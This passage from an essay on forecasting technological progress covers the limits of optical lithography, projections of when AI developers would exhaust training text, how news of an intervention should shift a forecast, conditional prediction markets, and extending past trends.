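Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Under the two formulas, that requirement limits the aperture to 0.5 ÷ 3, which is again about 0.167.

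Both formulas were correct, but the numbers that experts put into them changed. In 1978 manufacturers introduced aligners with glass lenses, which could have larger apertures than mirrors. Nikon and Canon entered the market in the early 1980s and improved lens design in ways that Western rivals took some years to match. Chipmakers learned to control their wafers more precisely, until they could work with a depth of focus only as large as the smallest feature, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k.

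The effect on the forecast limit is easy to calculate, keeping the wavelength at 240 nanometres throughout:

| Assumptions | Aperture | k | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' assumptions in the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger lenses and better focus control | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| Also the k achieved in production by 1994 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 microns |
| Also the k achieved in research by 1994 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

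The limit fell to a sixth of its original value without any change in the wavelength, which experts had regarded as the fundamental part of the problem. Henderson's explanation is that people in the industry had spent years making small improvements to one design, so they took its lenses, users and materials for granted and mistook current performance for an absolute limit.

Experts went on making the same kind of forecast. When Henderson wrote, they put the limit at about 0.2 microns, which implied that something else would replace optical lithography at the leading edge within three or four years. Griff Resor, in a later trade article, describes an industry roadmap that placed the end of optical lithography just before the 0.10-micron generation and named four possible successors. "This roadmap didn't last long," he writes. According to the industry site SemiWiki, chipmakers eventually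 took optical lithography to roughly the 14-nanometre generation. (The names of chip generations no longer match the size of their smallest features, so this isn't directly comparable with the limits in the table.)

Meanwhile, the rival paths repeatedly failed to replace optical lithography. Pease, reviewing attempts to get past the optical limit, says that researchers using electron beams drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature three years later. Several chipmakers started electron-beam and X-ray programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-rays. But a narrow electron beam prints slowly, and X-ray lithography needed very expensive sources and fragile masks drawn at the same size as the final circuit, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. Optical lithography also kept improving. The first X-ray aligners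 were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have needed to reach about 0.1 microns to replace optical ones.

A forecaster in 1980 might have expected chipmakers to keep shrinking circuits by switching to X-ray lithography. Circuits did keep shrinking, but because chipmakers improved the optical lithography they already used. When forecasters list the alternatives to a blocked path, they should include improvements to that path.

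### Forecasts that AI developers would run out of text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. In the early 2020s, developers improved these models largely by increasing computing power and text together. In November 2022, *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, estimated when the text would run out.

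They projected the size of future training datasets in two ways. One extended the past trend, in which the largest language datasets had grown by more than 50% a year and reached about 2 trillion words. The other started from forecasts of computing power and worked out how much text would make best use of it. (The ideal amount of text rises with the square root of the computing power, so a hundred times more computing calls for ten times more text.)

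They then compared these projections with the amount of text available. They estimated that there were between 4.6 and 17 trillion words of the high-quality text that developers preferred, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages. This stock was growing by only 4 or 5% a year. Their median dates for using up each kind of text were:

| Stock of text | Extending the past trend | Based on computing power |
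|---|---|---|
| High-quality | Mid-2024 | Early 2024 |
| Low-quality | 2032 | 2040 |

These dates assumed that developers would keep using text as before and make no major advance in getting more out of it. The team called those assumptions unrealistic. They thought high-quality text would almost certainly run out by 2027 if trends continued, but in a companion post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI training by 2040. Readers who saw only the exhaustion date could easily have mistaken a conditional forecast for a prediction that AI progress was about to slow.

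In June 2024 the researchers revised their median date for running out of high-quality text from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, gives two main reasons in its summary, *Will we run out of data?* Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

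Together these findings raised the estimate of the usable stock at least tenfold, but they moved the date by only about four years because datasets were growing exponentially. In 2022 the team had estimated that datasets doubled about every 16 months, and at that rate ten times as much text lasts a little over four years longer. This kind of forecast can therefore stay roughly right despite a large error in the estimated stock, but it is much more sensitive to a change in how developers use text.

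Developers could also make the text run out sooner by training small models on extra text, since small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Epoch AI calculated that the text would run out in 2027 if developers used this approach moderately, and in 2025 if they took it to an extreme.

The press mostly reported the shortage. Fortune (2024) warned that an AI "bottleneck" could hurt OpenAI and that systems like ChatGPT could soon run out of what kept making them smarter. The revised paper predicted that the existing approach would fail within a decade, but that developers would probably find other sources of data before then. Epoch AI noted that leading laboratories were spending far less on data than on computing power, and expected them to spend more on data as it became scarce.

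### How developers got around the shortage

One option was synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates. In 2024 Epoch AI thought synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Elsewhere there was a risk that models would learn to repeat one another's mistakes. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that a language model released by Meta in 2022 had got worse when researchers trained it on AI-generated text.

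Mathematics and coding are easier because a computer can often check the answer, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. The developer needs a supply of tasks and a reliable way to check the results, but no human-written solutions. Models trained this way can also work through a question at length before answering, so developers can get better answers by using more computing power on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known model to combine reinforcement learning with this extra computing per question.

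IEEE Spectrum reported that by 2025 laboratories were investing billions in reinforcement learning environments, simulated digital workplaces where models can practise. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel wrote that major gains in capability were coming from increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning. They had some stake in being right because they had predicted this in June 2025, but the laboratories' spending also supports their claim.

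Text still mattered after developers adopted these methods. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, and Kourabi and Patel say that developers were still improving pre-training. In February 2026, the NVIDIA researcher Eric Tramel gave a Berkeley lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, that covered the "data wall" and the worry that models trained on synthetic data will deteriorate. AllMind's *AI May Be Running Out Of Data, Stanford Report Warns*, a brief secondhand summary, says that according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, real-world training data could still run out within six years and synthetic data might not fully make up for the shortage.

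The new methods seem to have moved the limit, since developers now depend less on finding more text and more on having computing power and tasks whose results they can check. Such tasks are plentiful in programming but rarer in work such as management, where success may take years to judge. The shortage of text may also have slowed progress, but nobody knows how fast AI would have improved if developers had had unlimited text as well as the new methods.

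### When to count on an alternative

One objection is that if forecasters can always assume developers will find an alternative nobody has named yet, no obstacle can ever make the forecast later. The histories here might also encourage too much confidence, since they include many obstacles that developers overcame. Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates.

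But alternatives that nobody has named yet can also succeed. In 1977, few people outside the lens industry could have named the advances that Nikon and Canon were about to make. It is better to give unnamed alternatives an explicit probability of succeeding by a stated date. The forecaster can base it on how often developers got past comparable obstacles in a similar length of time, counting failures as well as successes.

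Suppose the forecaster gives unnamed paths a 10% chance of success by year 6, independent of the others. In the earlier example of two independent paths with a 30% chance each, this raises the chance of arrival from 51% to 56%. If the named paths had only a 5% chance each, including the unnamed paths would raise the chance of arrival from 10% to 19%. Unnamed paths therefore matter most when the named ones are unlikely to succeed, and a forecast that depends heavily on them deserves less confidence. If the named paths keep failing, the forecaster should usually lower the chance for unnamed ones too, because the failures suggest that the problem is hard.

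Forecasters can often do better by listing the alternative paths. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, although firms keep more of theirs secret. For each known path, the forecaster can ask whether anyone has demonstrated it, whether anyone is funding it, whether it shares the current path's obstacle, and how long switching to it would take.

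A demonstration is the strongest evidence when it meets the conditions of the arrival test. By 1963, electron beams had drawn finer lines than chipmakers needed, but they were too slow for mass production. A forecaster who considered only resolution would have wrongly judged them ready. For AI, success in mathematics and coding was good evidence that reinforcement learning would help with other checkable tasks, but weaker evidence that it would help with tasks that nobody can easily check.

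Funding matters because a path with no staff or equipment can't replace another quickly. A forecaster who gives an unfunded path a high chance of succeeding soon is assuming that somebody will fund it in time, and should say how likely that is. Funding doesn't guarantee success, though. IBM spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, and it still failed.

Several alternatives can be worth little more than one if they share an obstacle. Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer answers all reduce the need for human-written text, but they also use a lot of computing power. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow all three, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as independent chances of success.

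Switching times vary widely. In lithography, a generation of mirror-based aligners took four years from launch to become dominant, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*. Mask-makers first had to refine their production and start using electron beams. Extreme ultraviolet light, one of the four successors on the roadmap that Resor describes, reached mass production only in about 2019. American factories took around fifty years to replace steam-driven shafts and belts with electric motors, though that measures how fast the motors spread rather than when they first worked.

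The arrival date also depends on when work on the alternative begins. If the alternative takes four years and developers start on it only after the current path stalls in year 4, it will arrive in year 8. If they fund both paths from the beginning, it will be ready in year 4.

Sometimes no alternative arrives in time. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but it needed a closer fit between piston and cylinder than the older Newcomen engine did, and nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. Rosenberg describes how Watt had a tin cylinder hammered into shape around a block of hardwood, and how he tried to seal the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. None of this made the engine commercially practical. Watt had to wait until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a mill that could bore the cylinder properly. His first commercial engines started work in 1776, about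 seven years after the patent, though money troubles also held him up.

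## What news of an intervention should do to a forecast

Suppose a government announces a programme to clear the obstacle holding back a technology. The programme should make the technology arrive sooner. But governments seldom spend heavily on obstacles that are about to clear by themselves, so the announcement is also evidence that the obstacle is worse than it looked. A forecaster has to weigh the expected speed-up against this evidence, and should sometimes move the forecast date later even though the programme helps.

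In 1947 the CIA could have taken news of a huge Soviet mining effort as a sign both that the Soviet Union was short of ore and that the shortage might not last long.

### Seeing a programme and imposing one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, separates questions about seeing from questions about doing. His notation gives them different symbols:

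P(arrival by 2035 | programme) = the chance of arrival if we see developers launch a programme

P(arrival by 2035 | do(programme)) = the chance of arrival if somebody imposes the programme, whatever the state of the obstacle

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that nothing in a set of figures shows how they would change if somebody intervened. For example, a shop's past sales figures can't show what will happen if it doubles its price, because conditions may have been different when the price rose before. The analyst has to add an assumption about what causes what, and collecting more figures of the same kind won't test it.

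A forecaster who reads about a programme's launch needs to update on that news, while a minister deciding whether to launch one needs to estimate what launching it would do. They can therefore need different forecasts even if they agree on every fact about the technology.

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give more treatment to the patients they think are in most danger, so treated patients can fare worse than untreated ones even when the treatment works. *The role of 'confounding by indication' in assessing the effect of quality* (de Koning, Klazinga and colleagues, 2005) compared 28 people in the Netherlands who had suffered a first stroke with 58 who had not, all of whom had high blood pressure. Expert reviewers found shortcomings in the preventive care of 57% of the stroke patients and 69% of the others, so poor care seemed to protect against stroke.

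This is probably because the stroke patients had more risk factors, 6.1 on average against 4.4, and patients with more risk factors tended to get better care. When the researchers adjusted for this, the odds ratio for stroke after poor care rose from 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 would mean no link. The study was too small to rule out chance, and the doctors' records were incomplete.

Wyss, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case in *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment*. They studied older Americans with a history of stomach ulcers who had started taking drugs that reduce stomach acid. Those on a high dose had 2.77 times the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding of those on a low dose, although randomised trials suggest that the dose makes no difference. Doctors had probably given the high doses to patients with a history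 of worse bleeding. After the researchers adjusted for many details from insurance claims and doctors' notes, the ratio fell to 1.38, with a 95% range of 0.95 to 1.97.

Selection can also make a treatment look better than it is. Observational studies found that patients did better if an ambulance took them to a specialist cardiac arrest centre. In the randomised ARREST trial, 258 patients in each group died within 30 days. The *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* on the trial suggests that patients with better chances may have been more likely to go to the specialist centres in the earlier studies.

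Reversals of this kind are fairly common. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* compared 74 pairs of estimates, each with one from observational studies and one from randomised trials, and found that the two estimates pointed in opposite directions in 30 pairs. Many of those reversals could be noise, but in 13 the difference between the estimates was statistically significant.

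The firms that Rosenberg studied worked on whatever constrained them most, much as doctors treat the sickest patients, but private investors may prefer a technology that is nearly ready. When they invest, a forecaster has two reasons to expect an earlier date: the money helps, and the investors probably think success is close.

### A mild or a severe obstacle

An example with made-up numbers shows how much seeing and doing can differ. An obstacle is equally likely to be mild or severe. The developers know which it is, but the forecaster doesn't.

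| Obstacle | Arrival without a programme | Arrival with a programme | Chance that developers launch one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 years | 3.5 years | 20% |
| Severe | 8 years | 6 years | 80% |

The programme speeds up arrival in both cases. Before any news, the forecaster averages over everything that might happen:

if mild: (0.2 × 3.5) + (0.8 × 4) = 3.9 years

if severe: (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 8) = 6.4 years

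mean forecast: (0.5 × 3.9) + (0.5 × 6.4) = 5.15 years

Then the developers launch the programme. There was a 10% chance that the obstacle would be mild and they would launch, and a 40% chance that it would be severe and they would launch. The obstacle is therefore now 80% likely to be severe:

mean after a launch: (0.2 × 3.5) + (0.8 × 6) = 5.5 years

So the forecaster should move the date about four months later. If the developers had announced that there would be no programme, the obstacle would probably be mild and the mean would fall to 4.8 years.

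Now suppose an outside body imposes the programme without knowing anything about the obstacle, so the chance that the obstacle is severe stays at 50%. The mean is 6 years without a programme and (0.5 × 3.5) + (0.5 × 6), or 4.75 years, with one, so the imposed programme reduces the mean by 1.25 years.

Both the 5.5 and the 4.75 are weighted averages of the same two durations, 3.5 and 6 years. If the programme was imposed, the forecaster weights the durations by each obstacle's original probability, but if the developers chose to launch it, the forecaster first updates those probabilities to reflect that choice.

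The four-month change combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Learning that the obstacle is probably severe raises the mean from 5.15 to 5.9 years, if the chance of a programme in each case stays the same. Learning that the programme will definitely go ahead then lowers it to 5.5. A forecaster who subtracted the 1.25 years from 5.15 would get 3.9 years, which is 1.6 years too early.

None of this counts against the programme. The developers use it mainly for severe obstacles, where it helps more. If they had tossed a coin to decide whether to launch, the mean before the news would have been about 5.4 years instead of 5.15. But their choice also makes a launch bad news, because it suggests that the obstacle is severe.

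The mean also doesn't show how the shape of the forecast changes. News of a launch lowers the chance of arrival within 5 years from 50% to 20%, because the technology can arrive that soon only if the obstacle is mild. But it raises the chance of arrival within 7 years from 90% to 100%, because with the programme even a severe obstacle takes only 6 years. Whether a launch is good news therefore depends on how soon someone needs the technology.

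### News that forecasters already expected

Suppose instead that everyone knows the obstacle is severe. The launch now reveals nothing about the obstacle, so the forecaster should move the date earlier. It would be natural to move it from 8 years to 6, since those are the durations without and with the programme. But the forecaster already thought a launch was 80% likely, so the forecast stood at 6.4 years and should move only to 6.0. In general, when the news reveals nothing about the obstacle:

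change in the forecast = time saved × (1 − the probability already given to the launch)

Here that is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4 years. Subtracting the full two years from 6.4 would give 4.4 years, which is sooner than the technology can arrive even with the programme.

If the developers unexpectedly don't launch, the forecast moves from 6.4 to 8 years. An 80% chance of moving 0.4 years earlier balances a 20% chance of moving 1.6 years later, so the expected revision is zero. The expected revision is also zero when nobody knows how severe the obstacle is, because launching and not launching are then equally likely and move the forecast by 0.35 years in opposite directions.

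An unconditional forecast is an average over the conditions that might hold, so a forecaster who expects, on average, to move the date earlier next month already has a reason to move it today. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses prediction-market price movements to measure the value of information, reports that its starting prices passed three statistical checks of this rule.

Revisions can average zero even when good news is more likely than bad. With the known severe obstacle, four out of five forecasters would see a small change for the better, and the fifth would see a large one for the worse. A few small revisions in the same direction are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. When the COVID-19 vaccine forecasters moved their date earlier three times in a row, they might have been reacting too slowly or seen a run of good results.

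News can also leak before it is announced. Suppose a reliable rumour raises the chance of a launch from 80% to 95%. The forecast should then fall from 6.4 to 6.1 years, and the official announcement should lower it by only another 0.1 years. Anyone who judged the programme by the change on announcement day would conclude that it hardly mattered. *CruxBench* lists such early reactions among the problems with measuring news from market prices.

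Even when forecasters expect a programme, its size or timing can surprise them. If they expected a government to pay for one test facility and it pays for three, they should revise their forecasts for the extra two.

### From an announcement to an easier obstacle

In the example, any programme that is launched is certain to work. Real announcements come much earlier, before anyone has committed the money, built the capacity or put it to use. Even once the capacity is in use, it may not ease the obstacle.

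Programmes can fail early, like the Manhattan Project's centrifuge plant, or after heavy spending, like IBM's X-ray lithography.

Suppose a government announces a test facility that would save two years if everything went to plan. A forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the government commits the money, a 70% chance that a funded facility opens in time, an 80% chance that developers use it once it is open, and a 60% chance that using it eases the obstacle. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of success. Leaving aside what the announcement suggests about the obstacle, the expected saving changes as the project advances:

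| Stage reached | Chance that the obstacle eases | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Programme announced | 30% | 0.6 years |
| Money committed | 34% | 0.7 years |
| Facility open | 48% | 1.0 years |
| Facility in use | 60% | 1.2 years |
| Obstacle eased | 100% | 2.0 years |

Here the announcement should move the forecast date by 0.6 years, less than a third of the two years the government might claim. If the forecaster already thought the announcement was 50% likely, the forecast already included half of that effect, and the date should move by only 0.3 years. The largest single change comes at the end, when developers find out whether the facility solves their problem. A forecaster who moves the date by the full two years on the day of the announcement should expect to reverse most of that change.

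A forecast should allow for delay as well as failure. A facility that opens a year late may save one year instead of two, or none if another requirement has become the bottleneck by then. COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers, for example, fell far short of the American target for January 2021.

For factories and laboratories, the most useful evidence is the share of similar projects in the same industry that opened by the date first announced, and how late the others were. Forecasts about personal goals provide some indirect evidence of how outsiders treat announced plans. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 questions that users of the prediction market Manifold had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The answer was yes 45% of the time, 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For questions about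 outside events, the gap was only 0.9 points.

The error appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person who set the goal never bet, so those people weren't its source. On the first day, other traders pushed the prices of outside events down toward the rate at which such events usually happen, but they barely did so for people's goals. Most of the correction came late, and much of it came from the person who set the goal, whose orders accounted for 38% of the movement toward the true outcome, compared with an equivalent figure of 9% for outside events.

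A factory has contracts, lenders and engineers behind it, so this study doesn't justify taking 4.4 points off its chances. But forecasters judging an industrial plan can easily repeat the mistake of the traders, who saw a stated goal and knew little about progress toward it. Forecasters can partly avoid this by starting from the record of similar projects and then looking for signs of progress that are hard to fake, such as equipment orders, building permits and hiring.

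### What conditional markets measure

A conditional prediction market takes bets on an outcome and refunds them unless some other event happens. Traders could bet in one market on when a technology will arrive if the government funds a programme to develop it, and in another on when it will arrive if the government doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts isn't a reliable measure of the programme's effect, because traders also consider what the government's decision would reveal about the technology's prospects.

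In the mild-or-severe example, perfectly informed prices would imply a mean time to arrival of 5.5 years with a programme and 4.8 years without one. A minister who took the difference to be the programme's effect would conclude that it delays the technology by 0.7 years and would cancel it, even though it saves time in every case.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight (2022), describes a real market of this kind, in which traders gave an 18% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. Prices in related markets implied a 5.4% chance if NATO didn't. Some of the gap presumably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft fighting. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might take other risks.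 A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had already made the general argument.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional prices to guide decisions, an idea he later called futarchy when it applied to governments. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the proposal to a 1999 article. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the prices can be distorted even when the market makes the decision, which might seem to rule out the influence of anyone's hidden motives. In its example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 a contract for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

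Coin A is slightly the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because other traders may find out whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. According to an account that Hanson quotes, Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Traders priced coin B far above coin A until then, but the prices were right by the close.

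Funding decisions can also bias conditional prices. If a government drops a programme whenever its engineers report that the approach is hopeless, traders who bet on the programme get refunds in the cases where they would have lost. They will therefore pay too much, making the programme look better than it is. The mild-or-severe example has the opposite bias, so a forecaster can't correct conditional prices without knowing how the decision-maker chooses.

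Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts fixes the problem, as long as the organiser cancels all bets when the price ends below some threshold. Two traders might agree completely about what will happen if the bets stand but disagree about what would happen if the bets were cancelled. Any payout scheme gives both the same expected return, so they will bid the same, and the price can't reflect their disagreement.

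Hanson accepts that the prices in the coin example are badly biased, but he thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only when traders set prices before new information comes out and the decision-maker then acts on that information. He would prevent it by announcing the date of the decision and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market before each possible date and include waiting as one of the options.

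In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson considers a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of values the company's shares might have with and without the executive, while the board knows the exact values. He finds that market prices can make it look better to keep an executive whom the company should dismiss. But he chose the numbers in this example to produce the worst case, and he reports that the problem is rare across the other combinations he tried.

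Hanson may be right about decisions where traders know nearly as much as the board. But the bias appears when insiders know more than traders, and a technology's developers usually know far more than outsiders about how bad an obstacle is. A secretive company or a foreign government won't let its engineers bet on their own project. His remedies fit better where a public agency publishes its technical assessment and then votes on a fixed day.

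Making some decisions at random would remove the bias. Dynomight suggests that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does as they like. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. Traders then have to predict the effects of the decision itself, because they can't learn anything about an obstacle or anyone's motives from a coin toss.

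*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a market in which the decision-maker can still favour the option with the best forecast, provided that every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The organiser divides each payout by the probability of the option that was picked. If that option had a 5% chance, its bets pay 20 times as much, so traders have as much reason to be accurate about it as about the favourite. Chen and others developed the idea for this kind of rule earlier, and Wang and Pfeiffer adapted it to ordinary trading.

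The drawback is that a government would have to fund or refuse some large programmes by chance. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a more limited version, which rejects at random about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise accept. He says this would give good estimates of what happens without a change but could leave some bias in the estimates of what happens with one.

A reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. In the mild-or-severe example, they would. Suppose the developers randomly cancel 5% of the programmes they were going to launch. The obstacle is severe in 80% of both the cancelled and the launched cases. The cancelled cases take 7.2 years on average and the launched cases take 5.5, so the programme saves 1.7 years in the cases where the developers choose it. This is more than the 1.25 years an imposed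 programme saves, because the developers choose it mostly for severe obstacles. But if the market groups all cases without a programme together, the random cancellations are so few that they raise the mean only from 4.8 to 4.9 years, and the programme still looks harmful.

Some outcomes are nearly random without anyone randomising them. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of an election market that pays out only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is decided almost by chance. A forecaster could likewise compare programmes that narrowly won funding with programmes that narrowly missed it, although there may be too few of either to learn much.

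### When the probabilities are unknown

Forecasters rarely know how likely developers were to act in each case, which might seem to make the calculation useless. Doctors' decisions pose the same difficulty. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, which sets out the RECORD-PE reporting guideline, explains that confounding by indication is hard to assess because it depends on what an individual doctor expected for an individual patient.

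But the forecaster doesn't need every probability to know which way to move. A launch should move the mean later only if:

(delay from a severe obstacle) × (extra chance that it is severe) > time the programme saves

In the example, a severe obstacle takes 4 years longer than a mild one without a programme. The chance that the obstacle is severe is 80% if the developers launch the programme and 20% if they decide not to, a difference of 60 percentage points. Multiplying the 4-year delay by this extra chance gives 2.4 years. The programme saves less than that when the developers launch it, 1.7 years on average, so the launch is bad news. If the programme could cut a severe obstacle from 8 years to 4, it would save 3.3 years on average and the launch would be good news.

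The forecaster can then vary the input that is hardest to know, which is usually how selective the developers are:

| Chance of a launch if mild | Chance of a launch if severe | Mean before the news | Mean after a launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5.60 years | 4.00 years | 1.60 years earlier |
| 50% | 50% | 5.38 years | 4.75 years | 0.63 years earlier |
| 40% | 60% | 5.30 years | 5.00 years | 0.30 years earlier |
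| 20% | 80% | 5.15 years | 5.50 years | 0.35 years later |
| 10% | 90% | 5.08 years | 5.75 years | 0.68 years later |

When the two chances add up to 100%, as they do here, the update changes direction at about 31% and 69%. Developers' action is therefore bad news only if they are more than twice as likely to act on a severe obstacle as on a milder one. If their preference for severe obstacles is only moderate, their action is still good news, but less so.

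A forecaster can often use a range instead of an exact estimate. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) covers methods for putting limits on an effect when the data can't determine its exact size, and a forecaster can do something similar by hand. Suppose the chance of a launch is between 20% and 40% if the obstacle is mild, and between 60% and 80% if it is severe. Working through the extremes of these ranges shows that the forecast should move to somewhere between 0.30 years earlier and 0.35 years later. The forecaster doesn't know the direction, but can be confident that the launch justifies a change of no more than about four months.

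Information about the obstacle is more useful than a better guess about the developers. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* advises medical researchers to measure the severity of the disease where they can, and forecasters should likewise measure the severity of the obstacle. Once they know how bad it is, they can learn nothing more about it from the launch of a programme, and they only need to work out how much of that programme the forecast already included.

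Some forecasters won't know whether the developers prefer to attack the worst obstacles or the most promising ones. If they think the first and fourth rows of the table are equally likely to be right, a launch leaves the chance of a severe obstacle at 50%. They should then move the date about seven or eight months earlier, as if the developers had tossed a coin.

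## What a past trend already includes

Forecasters can also reach a date without naming any obstacles, by plotting a technology's past improvement and extending the line. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft, which had risen from about 7 km/h on the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to more than 1,200 km/h. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on technology trends, the line implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years. Nobody knew how to build one at the time, but the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

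The Air Force didn't have to predict the Soviet rocket programme to get this right. Governments and companies had been paying people to fly faster for fifty years, and the line assumed that they would carry on. (People retell this forecast because it came true, so it is weak evidence that such lines usually work.)

### Counting the same progress twice

A smooth trend usually results from many interventions. Governments fund research, companies build bigger factories, and engineers work on whatever is limiting progress. A forecaster who extends the trend already assumes that such efforts will continue, so adding the effect of the next one counts it twice.

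Suppose the cost of a technology has fallen by 8% a year for two decades, while the government launched a new support programme every few years. Without the programmes, the cost would have fallen by 6% a year. The technology will become competitive when its cost falls to a third of today's, and the government has just announced another programme of the usual size.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach a third of today's cost |
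|---|---|---|
| Programmes continue as before | 8% | 13.2 years |
| Forecaster adds the new programme to the trend | 10% | 10.4 years |
| Programmes stop | 6% | 17.8 years |

Adding the new programme to the trend makes the forecast almost three years too early. But the last row shows why other forecasters distrust trends, because the 8% depended on continued funding.

Many trends also need inputs that grow every year. If progress has relied on spending 25% more each year, spending must rise about ninefold in a decade and 87-fold in two decades to continue the trend. Progress will probably slow once developers can't raise that much money, even if the technology itself has no limit. A forecaster who extends the trend should check whether its inputs can keep growing throughout the forecast period.

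### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was often lower when inflation was higher. A government that kept inflation high to reduce unemployment would gain jobs only until workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices.

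Technology trends also depend on what people expect. Forecasters often relate a technology's cost to the total amount produced, on the theory that producers learn by making things. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that total production may instead indicate how much profit a technology could earn, which determines how hard people work on improving it. If so, a government that makes one large purchase and then leaves the market may get less improvement than past data suggest, while one that credibly promises to buy for ten years may get more.

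A trend can change a lot when the conditions behind it change, and the past trend in IBM's hard disks depended on the company facing little competition. According to The Technium, IBM increased the density of its disks by about 25% a year from 1956 until around 1990. It held the patents, and that pace kept it comfortably profitable. Then competitors making smaller disks began to improve faster, and in 1990 IBM raised its target to 60% a year. Over ten years, density grows ninefold at 25% a year and 110-fold at 60%.

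The essay's other example is harder to interpret. The cost of sending data over American networks halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months afterwards. Deregulation came at about that time, but so did optical fibre and a way of sending many signals down one strand, so we can't attribute the whole speed-up to deregulation.

Some trends have also continued through large changes in who was working on them and why. Disk density was rising exponentially decades before anyone named the trend, so belief in the trend can't have started it. The Lucas critique gives forecasters a reason to find out which conditions supported a trend and whether an intervention changes any of them.

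### Telling a continuation from a departure

An intervention is part of the trend if similar ones took place while the trend was forming and the new one only keeps inputs growing at their past rate. It departs from the trend if it changes that rate or how much progress each unit of input produces.

Suppose research spending on a technology has grown by 25% a year and now stands at $1 billion. Staying on trend would take $1.25 billion next year. If companies plan to spend $1.1 billion and the government announces $150 million, spending will be exactly on trend, and the forecaster shouldn't move the date earlier than the trend implies. If the government announces $400 million, total spending will be $1.5 billion, or 20% above trend, but only the extra $250 million is a departure from the trend. If the government announces nothing, spending will fall 12% short of trend, and the forecaster should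 expect slower progress.

The forecaster has to judge a programme's size relative to the field's total spending. A $150 million programme would have been a big departure from the trend when the field spent $200 million a year, but it is routine when the field spends $1 billion.

A rule change can be a departure from past practice even if nobody spends more, as when regulators began reviewing COVID-19 vaccine data before the trials had finished.

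News that a programme will continue can still justify a revision if the forecaster doubted it would. In the cost example, a forecaster who saw a 20% chance that the programmes would stop would have a mean forecast of 14.1 years, and confirmation that they will continue would lower it to 13.2. The same reasoning applies to the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which has lasted through years of rapid growth in computing power.

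### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this to other technologies:

cost = today's cost × (cumulative output ÷ today's cumulative output)^(−b)

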